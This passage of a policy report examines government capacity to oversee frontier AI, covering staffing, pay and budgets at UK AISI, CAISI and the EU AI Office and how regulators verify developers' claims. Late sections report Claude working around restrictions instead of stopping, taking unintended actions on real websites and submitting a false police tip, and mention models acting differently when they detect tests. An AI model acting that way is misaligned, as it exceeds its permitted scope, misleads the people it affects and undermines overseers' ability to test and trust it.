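Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term or fill in the details. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within that authority and used it reasonably. The ruling also left in place judges' deference to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a particular model completed a hacking exercise. In the example above, Congress could let the agency define "serious cyber risk" but state what harm the definition must address and require a review every year. Members could write that law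 without choosing a benchmark, but they would need enough technical understanding to see which decisions would soon need revising and which they should make themselves.

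## Whether governments can hire and keep AI specialists

The bodies that test frontier models, unlike Congress's advisers, need people who can design evaluations, and they compete for them with developers that pay far more. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office have all tried to build technical teams over the past three years, with uneven success.

### How many people each body has

UK AISI has the largest team of the three. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, lists about 200 staff, with over 100 in technical roles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The technical team seems to have grown while the total fell, although the two totals may count contractors and borrowed staff differently. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking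 in AI* (2026) reports only about 100 employees in May, which is consistent with a count of technical staff alone.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The New York Times gives a much larger figure, £360 million, which appears to cover several years. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is almost two years of funding at the current rate.

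CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP gives a figure of $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. When the loan runs out, CAISI will have only its regular allocation.

The America First Policy Institute's count of 20 to 30 full-time staff dates from before CAISI took its present name, and some people have since left. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That would be a tenth of the staff if the team had 30 people.

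The EU AI Office's staff are harder to count because press reports describe different parts of the Office. In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

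Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported at about the same time that two units had a total of 71 people. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. The second seems to be the unit that Virkkunen and Stan counted. If it had 36 people, the compliance unit had about 35. The drop from "over 40" to 36 could mean that people left, or only that someone counted differently.

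The most recent figure for the two units that matter most for frontier AI is 71 people, about half of them in the safety unit. The Office as a whole has also grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 200 (June 2026) | 20 to 30 full-time (before its 2026 renaming) | Over 140 (spring 2026) |
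| Technical or safety staff | Over 100 technical (June 2026) | Not counted separately | 36 in the safety unit (July 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | €46.5 million (reported autumn 2025) |
| Pay for specialists | £65,000 to £145,000 (August 2026) | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale in Washington (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
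| Hiring | Skills tests and two to four interviews; a faster approval route on trial (2026) | Federal hiring, guest researchers and nonprofit partners (March 2026) | Several months (autumn 2025) |
| Known departures | Chief scientist and some alignment researchers (2026) | Two directors and other staff (2026) | At least two people to UK AISI (2025) |

The top British salary for specialists below senior leadership is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the top of the ordinary American scale. CAISI's small size therefore has more to do with its budget than with its pay. But CAISI has an office in San Francisco, where the same salary may attract fewer people than in London because the city is full of AI developers.

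### Why public pay falls so far short

Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure pay packages, and a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the EU AI Office's salaries would be attractive in almost any other sector.

Governments usually fix pay by grade. A manager who wants to hire one exceptional engineer cannot offer more, because the grade also covers lawyers, economists and administrators whose skills are less scarce. Raising pay for the whole grade would be expensive and would do little to fill the one vacancy.

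The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical specialists an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical recruits, lists five pay levels. At the highest, a specialist earns £145,000, made up of a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The level below has the same base salary, so the difference in pay between the two comes entirely from the allowance.

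The arrangement also limits the government's pension costs. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the full £145,000. A candidate comparing the job with one at a developer therefore has to account for a generous public pension that covers only part of the pay.

Governments find it even harder to match AI companies' shares than their salaries. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. At those values, a $100,000 stake would grow to $22.5 million, ignoring any new shares issued to other investors.

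Some candidates would accept the pay but cannot meet the other conditions. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, which excludes many of the people who might want the job. Transformer reports political pressure to balance staff nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is more an unspoken wish than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says Europe's own specialists often leave for higher pay in the United States or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

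Britain is more flexible about nationality. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But security vetting can limit what a foreign recruit may do. The two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An American who moves to London for a two-year post might qualify for the lower two only as the post ends. Not every role needs vetting, so this person could still test models, but might be unable to discuss the results with intelligence officials who know how attackers would use the models.

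Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, describes this problem in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He also thinks some well-meant hiring practices, including standard interview panels and the removal of names from applications, can make niche talent harder to spot. A panel that asks every candidate the same general questions may miss the one who has built a widely used test of AI agents. However, these practices exist to prevent favouritism, and a body that recruits from a small community whose members know one another has good reason to want some protection against it.

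Governments also lose applicants when they hire slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI and other technologies, told Transformer that some candidates for the EU AI Office took other jobs while they waited. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had accepted it by the end of July 2026.

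Governments also limit how many people a department may employ. In May 2026 Emran Mian, then the senior civil servant at UK AISI's parent department, wrote to a parliamentary committee about replacing temporary outside workers with permanent staff. He said this could require exempting early-career recruitment schemes from headcount limits (Mian, 2026, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*). Because contractors do not count towards these limits, a department may have to keep paying them even when employees would be cheaper.

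### Why specialists join anyway, and how long they stay

Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, according to the New York Times. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, then reported the weakness to OpenAI so the company could fix it. Few other employers could offer the same pre-release access to models from several rival companies.

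Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's research director in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and short of resources. He expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, but later decided he had been wrong. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, he explained that developers pursue only a narrow range of approaches to safety, which leaves plenty for outsiders to investigate. Work that needs very large training runs or full access to a model's internals is still easier inside a company.

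Irving also influenced policy directly. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024. A researcher at a developer might wait years for a similar chance. Irving adds that the institute met less bureaucratic friction over time because its good results persuaded officials to give it more freedom.

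These accounts come from people who took the job and liked it, and some of them were also recruiting. They show that for some specialists a sense of public purpose can make up for a large loss of income, but not how many others turned an offer down or whether those people had skills the institute still lacks.

Keeping people may be harder than attracting them, especially at senior level. Irving left after about two years, for family reasons, and planned to start a nonprofit research organisation near San Francisco. Researchers from the institute's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, have also helped found Resolution, a nonprofit with similar aims. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits, though without shares like those developers offer. The grant equals 16 years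 of CAISSI's current allocation. Governments therefore compete with philanthropists as well as companies, including for people motivated mainly by public benefit.

UK AISI has also changed its director twice in about a year. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior government job, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would replace him. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in August 2026 and that Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, took over. The advert for the director's job includes a non-binding expectation that the director will stay at least three years.

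Some of this movement keeps expertise within government. Ilott's promotion put someone who knew the institute in charge of a wider area of AI policy. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and was the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

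Specialists also move between public bodies. The EU AI Office recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and at least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. Such moves spread good methods but don't increase the number of specialists working for governments.

All three bodies have had more trouble staffing senior posts than junior ones. CAISSI has no permanent director, after one lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. The EU AI Office had no head of its safety unit for more than a year after it opened. UK AISI was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors on its jobs page in October 2026. The causes differ, and CAISSI's troubles were partly political, but senior researchers usually give up more money than recent graduates do to work in government, and fewer people can do the senior jobs.

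Slow hiring and high turnover both reduce the work a public body gets from a specialist post. For example, if a post takes six months to fill and its holder stays for two years, it is empty for a fifth of the time. If new recruits also need six months to learn the work, the public body gets full performance for only 18 months out of every 30, or 60% of the time. If they stay for four years, the share rises to 78% (42 months out of 54). Cutting the time to fill the post to two months would raise the share for two-year recruits from 60% to 69%, without any increase in pay.

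### What it would cost to staff CAISSI

IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it. A limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million. It would test models more often and more thoroughly, help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks on services such as banks and utilities.

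The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing outside expertise into government. These add up to $52 million. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

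IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to include benefits and other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 a person. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and sets aside a further 10% of the new total for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. Applied to every member of staff, this gives the full cost of one post:

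$195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000 a year

At this cost per person, $26 million would pay for about 57 people and $84 million for about 184. These figures are rough because IFP uses one salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. But they fit what is known about existing teams. CAISI's funding of $10 million to $15 million would pay for 22 to 33 people, close to the 20 to 30 that the America First Policy Institute counted. UK AISI's £66 million comes to £330,000 (about $440,000) for each of its 200 staff, although some of it goes to outside researchers as grants.

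Doubling salaries to $390,400 would shrink the team that a fixed $84 million budget can support. If other costs per post stayed the same, each post would cost about $651,000, and the budget would pay for 129 people instead of 184. If benefits, overheads and the other items rose in proportion, it would pay for only 92. The new salary would still be well below the seven-figure packages that developers can offer.

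Higher pay might also persuade people to stay longer, but that alone would not make up for the smaller team. If new recruits again need six months to learn the work, a team of 184 people who each stay for two years has about 138 fully trained members at any time, while a team of 129 who each stay for four years has about 113. Doubling everyone's pay would therefore be worthwhile only if it also attracted much better people.

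It would make more sense to pay a few people much more. Doubling the salaries of 20 senior specialists would cost $3.9 million a year, about the same as nine ordinary posts. The raises may well be worth having nine fewer junior staff if those specialists can design a test that nobody else on the team could, or recruit others who want to work with them. IFP similarly recommends placing most technical staff at or above the top ordinary grade, with special pay authorities for senior researchers and team leaders.

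The administration has asked Congress for a budget close to the limited version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) lists an increase for the centre from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for about 61 people. IFP puts the request at $27 million. In November, ABC News was still reporting an allocation of $10 million.

The centre would also be growing while NIST's funding fell. The House's draft budget would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, 14% less than in 2026. IFP estimates that about 70% of the account that funds the laboratories is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move money to CAISSI from other work. But raising CAISSI's funding from $28 million to $84 million in this way would take nearly 8% of the laboratories' money, which also funds cybersecurity work and the measurement standards that industry relies on.

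### Ways to find people and money

Governments can bring in expertise by several routes, and the fastest ones tend to last the shortest time.

| Route | Speed | Cost to the public body | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Usually months | About $456,000 a post at CAISSI, on IFP's assumptions | Good if people stay and the budget holds |
| Special pay scales | Quick once officials approve them | High per person, modest if few people qualify | Depends on continued approval |
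| Secondments | Often weeks | Low when the home employer keeps paying | Ends when the person goes home |
| Fellowships | Depends on when each group starts | Moderate; a donor may pay | Often one or two years |
| Training existing staff | Weeks for the basics | Low | Good, but knowledge ages |
| Supporting foundation | Slow, since it may need a new law | Donors pay | Depends on donors |
| Fees on developers | Slow, since they need a law | Developers pay | Good until the law changes |

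Direct hiring is the only one of these routes that has produced a large technical team so far. UK AISI combined it with special pay and its own recruitment process, which includes coding tests and technical interviews. According to Wallich, the institute has also tried "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring while keeping the normal rules on interviews and oversight. The quicker hiring should help more with the delays than with the pay gap. A candidate with a rival offer that expires in two weeks may accept a lower salary from an employer that can decide in time.

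The EU AI Office is also hiring directly, but slowly. In its 2026 recruitment round, the Commission advertised contract positions in the two units, which together have 71 staff, and it expects about 40 posts to open during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200. The new staff will arrive months after the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In the meantime, the Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who add knowledge but are not full-time investigators.

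Secondments work faster, because the person already has a job and often a clearance. Federal agencies can lend staff to CAISI, sometimes for free, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets it borrow people from outside the federal government, such as university researchers. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes how CAISI also invites guest researchers and works with nonprofits. IFP calls loans from other agencies and similar measures piecemeal, and does not think they could staff even the limited version of the centre. Secondments suit short jobs that need rare knowledge. For example, a biologist from a national laboratory could spend three months checking whether a test measures skills that matter in real laboratory work.

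Fellowships and fixed terms can bring in larger groups. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms across the federal government. Most of them would be early in their careers, and much of the work would be building software and modernising data systems, so the programme's size is a poor guide to how many people will be able to test a frontier model. Two years is also a short time to learn an agency's work and then use that knowledge. A fellowship has more lasting value if the agency can offer its best fellows a permanent job at the end.

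Specialist fellowships can help an agency decide whom to hire, because seeing someone's research over several months gives it better evidence than an interview could. Wallich now works at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that is relaunching the Astra Fellowship for AI safety researchers, partly to make these researchers easier to find.

Training existing civil servants reaches more people for less money. A course that Wallich and a colleague developed at UK AISI reached over 400 people. It could teach a health department official when to call in a specialist, but not how to do the specialist's job. Training therefore complements hiring well but is a poor replacement for it, although trained officials may stay in government long after a specialist on a two-year term has left.

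IFP also wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to support NIST. Companies and philanthropies could give it money for fellowships and joint projects that are awkward to fund from a normal agency budget. IFP accepts that CAISI would still need public money for its core work. Donors could stop giving, and some might be developers whose models CAISI tests. An earlier version of the bill lapsed, and the current one will too unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

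Fees would make developers pay for oversight by law instead of by choice. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that the governor signed in December 2025, provides for such fees. If six large developers shared the cost of a fully equipped CAISSI equally, each would pay $14 million a year, which is small compared with the pay packages developers offer their best researchers. Fees would also make the centre less dependent on annual budget negotiations in Congress.

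With so few companies paying, however, developers would gain influence over the agency that tests them if they could negotiate their share of the fees or avoid it by cooperating less. A fixed formula in the law would reduce this risk. Legislators would also have to let the agency spend the fees on specialists, because even a well-funded agency may be unable to hire them if its pay scale stops at $195,200 or it has reached its headcount limit.

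## Whether regulators can check what developers tell them

Even excellent specialists at a public body need facts to examine, and most facts about a new frontier model start inside the company that trained it. They reach governments through published reports, voluntary tests, access before release, incident reports, whistleblowers and formal legal requests. How far officials can rely on each channel depends on who chooses the information and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

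### Published reports and voluntary tests

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, scores and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, how hard its testers try and which results to publish, and officials cannot see the results it leaves out. Officials can repeat some of the tests once the model is on sale, but only on the version with its safeguards in place. By then, anyone who wants to misuse the model can use it too.

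In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups and a number of researchers and politicians object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and training compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Compute is a good example because a developer's figure decides which rules apply. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the training uses 40% of that capacity:

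10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose the computation used to train a model is just above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the company says that training took only 25 days, the total falls to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ and the automatic presumption of systemic risk no longer applies. An official could check the claim against electricity use or a cloud provider's bills, but would need to know that running chips at 40% of their peak performance is plausible and that 20% is low enough to question.

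Voluntary testing agreements give officials better evidence by letting them examine models themselves. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The government's testers planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to an article on longform.social.

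Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains that the newer agreements also let testers examine models with their safeguards removed. A model that refuses to write an attack program may be unable to write one, or may only have been trained to refuse. With the safeguards off, testers can measure what the model can do. They can then switch the safeguards on and test how well they work.

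The developer still chooses whether to sign an agreement, which models to send, when to send them and whether to act on the feedback. Testers can verify how their own copy performs, but the developer may change the model before releasing it. Officials could ask for a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version on sale. To be sure of the comparison, they would need to compute the second fingerprint themselves on the developer's servers.

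Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which limits what any test can show. Congress learns less than it could from the American tests because CAISI has halted its public reports.

### Early access under the executive order

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Developers and the government choose these partners together. Developers can also ask whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. The order protects their secrets through confidentiality and intellectual property terms, but it doesn't require them to ask or to offer access.

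The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the classified tests, wants access to every model. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, August 2026).

Outsiders know little else about the arrangement. The White House finished the detailed framework in August and planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who gets early access. The White House had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its access,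 which depends on the same companies' consent.

Critics from different political camps doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a licensing system in practice, noting that the administration had ended public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion.

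If the critics are right, officials can probably get more from developers than the order requires. But developers can't tell from such pressure what they have to hand over. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a process that ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines. A developer in that position may offer whatever it thinks will satisfy the officials.

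The NSA can verify a model's cyber abilities with tests that few others could run. Because the questions are secret, developers cannot train their models to do well on them, but nobody outside the agency will find a faulty one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes outside assessors who could catch errors. The classified tests also cover only cyber abilities, so the NSA would have no reason to designate a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

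### Incident reports and whistleblowers

When something goes wrong, the developer is often the first to know. It decides whether the event counts as an incident, when to report it and how to describe it. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026).

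That is only weak evidence in favour of voluntary reporting, because the Commission was days away from gaining its enforcement powers and the organisations that the models had hacked might have discovered the attacks themselves. An incident that no victim could notice would be a harder test of voluntary reporting.

When an incident has a victim, officials can check the developer's records against the victim's. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did on its servers, and OpenAI's could show what instructions the agents had received and what they wrote to one another.

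Developers have less control over whistleblowers, although they decide which employees can see which documents. The EU AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those companies may notice faults the developer has not mentioned, because they run the model on their customers' work.

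An insider can tell officials that a document exists, which is often what they most need to know. But the insider may be mistaken, bear a grudge or have left before the company fixed the problem. An allegation that managers ignore safety warnings is hard to check, but if the insider says that testers wrote a report on a particular date recommending a delay, an official with legal powers can demand that report. UK AISI, which has no such powers, could only ask for it.

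### The EU's first formal requests

The EU's experience before August 2026 suggests that a legal duty does little without enforcement. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking them. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that some smaller developers had been forthcoming. An official said the larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including in the training data summary the Act already required.

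Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand the documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to check their compliance with the Act. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online text of the Act, requires each request to state its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The Act's panel of independent scientific experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

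The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with formal powers available when the dialogues are not enough. Dialogues are quicker and friendlier, but the Commission bases its questions partly on what developers have already told it.

Sources differ on when the first formal requests went out. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August. Borak (2026) reported them two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), dated 9 September, places them "this week", but it relies on an earlier press report, so late August is more likely.

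The accounts also differ on which companies received which requests. Borak's source, a Commission spokesman, said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Nemko Digital describes two sets of letters, one to more than 30 companies about copyright and another to selected developers of the most advanced models about security. Both accounts could be right if the spokesman was counting both sets.

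The questions in the security letters covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions about evaluators are well chosen because, if a developer says it gave evaluators full access and adopted their advice, the Commission can check with the evaluators. It has no similar outside source for a developer's account of how it monitors customers, and would have to examine the monitoring records or test the system.

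According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the summer's incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary documents the AI Office had found insufficient. A Commission spokesperson, cited in Uuk's newsletter, said it had asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

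A European victim could confirm where the EU was affected, and the developers could document a change in practice. The number of incidents is much harder to check, because it can come only from the developers' logs, and only if someone has searched them for the right things. A company that searched for successful break-ins, for example, would not count an agent that tried and failed.

By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but the Commission could still argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Until this is settled, a developer that believes the Act does not apply has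 a reason to answer the Commission's questions narrowly.

### Why silence can count as bad news

A result in economics seems to make much of this compulsion unnecessary. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that when a seller's claims can be verified, buyers who treat silence as bad news may learn everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

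Suppose 100 developers each have a safety score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A regulator can check any score that a developer discloses but cannot force anyone to disclose. If everyone stays silent, the regulator's best guess for each is the average, 50, so every developer above 50 is better off disclosing. The regulator then knows that the silent ones average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses as well. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by disclosing, at which point the regulator has learned the scores without compelling anyone.

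This would help UK AISI and CAISI, which depend on voluntary cooperation. But the argument works only under certain conditions, all of them hard to meet in frontier AI. The regulator must be able to verify each claim, know that the developer has a result to report, and notice when one is missing. Disclosure must also be a small burden for the developer, which must have something to lose if it is judged badly.

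A developer can mislead a regulator even when every number it publishes is true. Suppose it runs five tests of the same property, and the model's scores vary at random between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. If the developer reports only the highest score, it will report 83 on average. A regulator who knows about all five tests will discount that score, but one who has heard of only the reported test will probably accept it.

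Developers can also have good reasons not to disclose information. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons capabilities might help someone build a weapon, and the details of a safeguard can help people get around it. A regulator cannot treat silence as a sign of bad results when a careful developer would also stay silent. Confidential reporting to the government removes most of this risk, but legislators and the public then cannot draw the same conclusions as the officials who see the reports.

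A regulator or parliamentary committee can notice that a test result is missing only if it knows what a complete report would contain. In the United States, outsiders cannot see who is taking part in the NSA's tests, so they cannot tell a developer that refuses from one that cooperates quietly.

When a developer withholds information, people may assume the worst, but this pushes the developer to disclose only if their suspicion harms it. A suspicious customer can buy another product, whereas UK AISI can warn ministers but cannot stop a release. The EU has less need of this pressure because it can fine a developer for not answering its questions.

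### When the developer may not know either

The condition that fails most often may be that the developer has a result to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, examines this problem. If 25 of the 100 developers in the example above have never run the safety test, and the regulator cannot tell which ones, a developer's silence no longer proves that it scored badly.

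Developers that ran the test and scored below 33 can now stay silent. There are about 25 of them, a third of those that know their score, and their average score is about 17. The models of the 25 developers that never ran the test would average 50 if tested. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so its best guess for a silent developer is halfway between the two averages, about 33. A developer with a score of 20 therefore does better by saying nothing.

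A law can make it harder for developers to claim ignorance by requiring all of them to run certain tests and keep the results. The AI Act already requires evaluations for models with systemic risk. Such requirements work well for tests that the law can specify, but no list of tests will cover everything an agent might do on the open internet.

Anthropic's experience shows how late a developer can learn what its models have done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

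In July, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and other outlets covered the case.

If an official had asked Anthropic in August for a complete list of incidents, the company might have given an honest answer that left this one out. A reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped. If the law gave developers 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, a company that took seven weeks to find one could report it nine weeks after it happened and still comply.

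The police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had written the false tip they received. Anthropic had records of its tests but had not found the relevant entry. Requiring agents to identify themselves to the websites they visit would help recipients report such messages. Requiring developers to search their logs regularly would help them find the messages themselves, if a regulator could check how thorough the searches were.

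Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing account, which is evidence that developers sometimes report bad news. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's activity the review covered, and the company itself judged the harm to be "minimal".

### What a public test would add

Even honest reports from developers can be incomplete, so the obvious remedy is for a public body to run its own tests. Some invented figures show what that body would gain and what new work it would take on.

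Suppose that developers release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and their reports flag five of the dangerous ones. That leaves 95 unflagged models, of which five (5.3%) are dangerous. A public body then tests all 95. Its test catches four of the five dangerous models (80%) but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones (10%).

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by developers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
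| Flagged by the public test | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Flagged by neither | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| All models | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Among unflagged models, the dangerous share falls from 5.3% to 1.2% (one in 82). The test also flags 13 models, of which only four are dangerous. Officials who block all 13 keep nine useful products off the market, but if they let all 13 through because most flags are false alarms, the test achieves nothing.

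Telling the four dangerous models from the nine safe ones takes expertise. Experts have to read the model's work, check whether a test question was faulty, and judge whether an ability shown in the test would matter outside it. They also make mistakes. If they correctly identified three of the four dangerous models and cleared eight of the nine safe ones, officials would release 91 models, of which two, or 2.2%, would be dangerous. That share is higher than if officials had blocked every flagged model, but they would hold back only one safe model instead of nine.

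The gain shrinks if officials copy the developers' methods and so miss the same models. Suppose their test catches only one of the five remaining dangerous models and still flags nine safe ones. The dangerous share of the unflagged models then falls only from 5.3% to 4.7%. Testing also can't catch models that developers don't submit.

Nobody knows how often the tests catch dangerous models, because measuring this requires models already known to be dangerous, and testers have very few. Expert review is also slow. If a team takes two weeks to investigate each flagged model, 13 models will take half a year, and the public bodies that test models have small teams.

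### Claude Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos. IFP describes it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large-scale cyber attacks on their own. Specialists had warned for more than a year that such models were coming, but the US government was largely unprepared.

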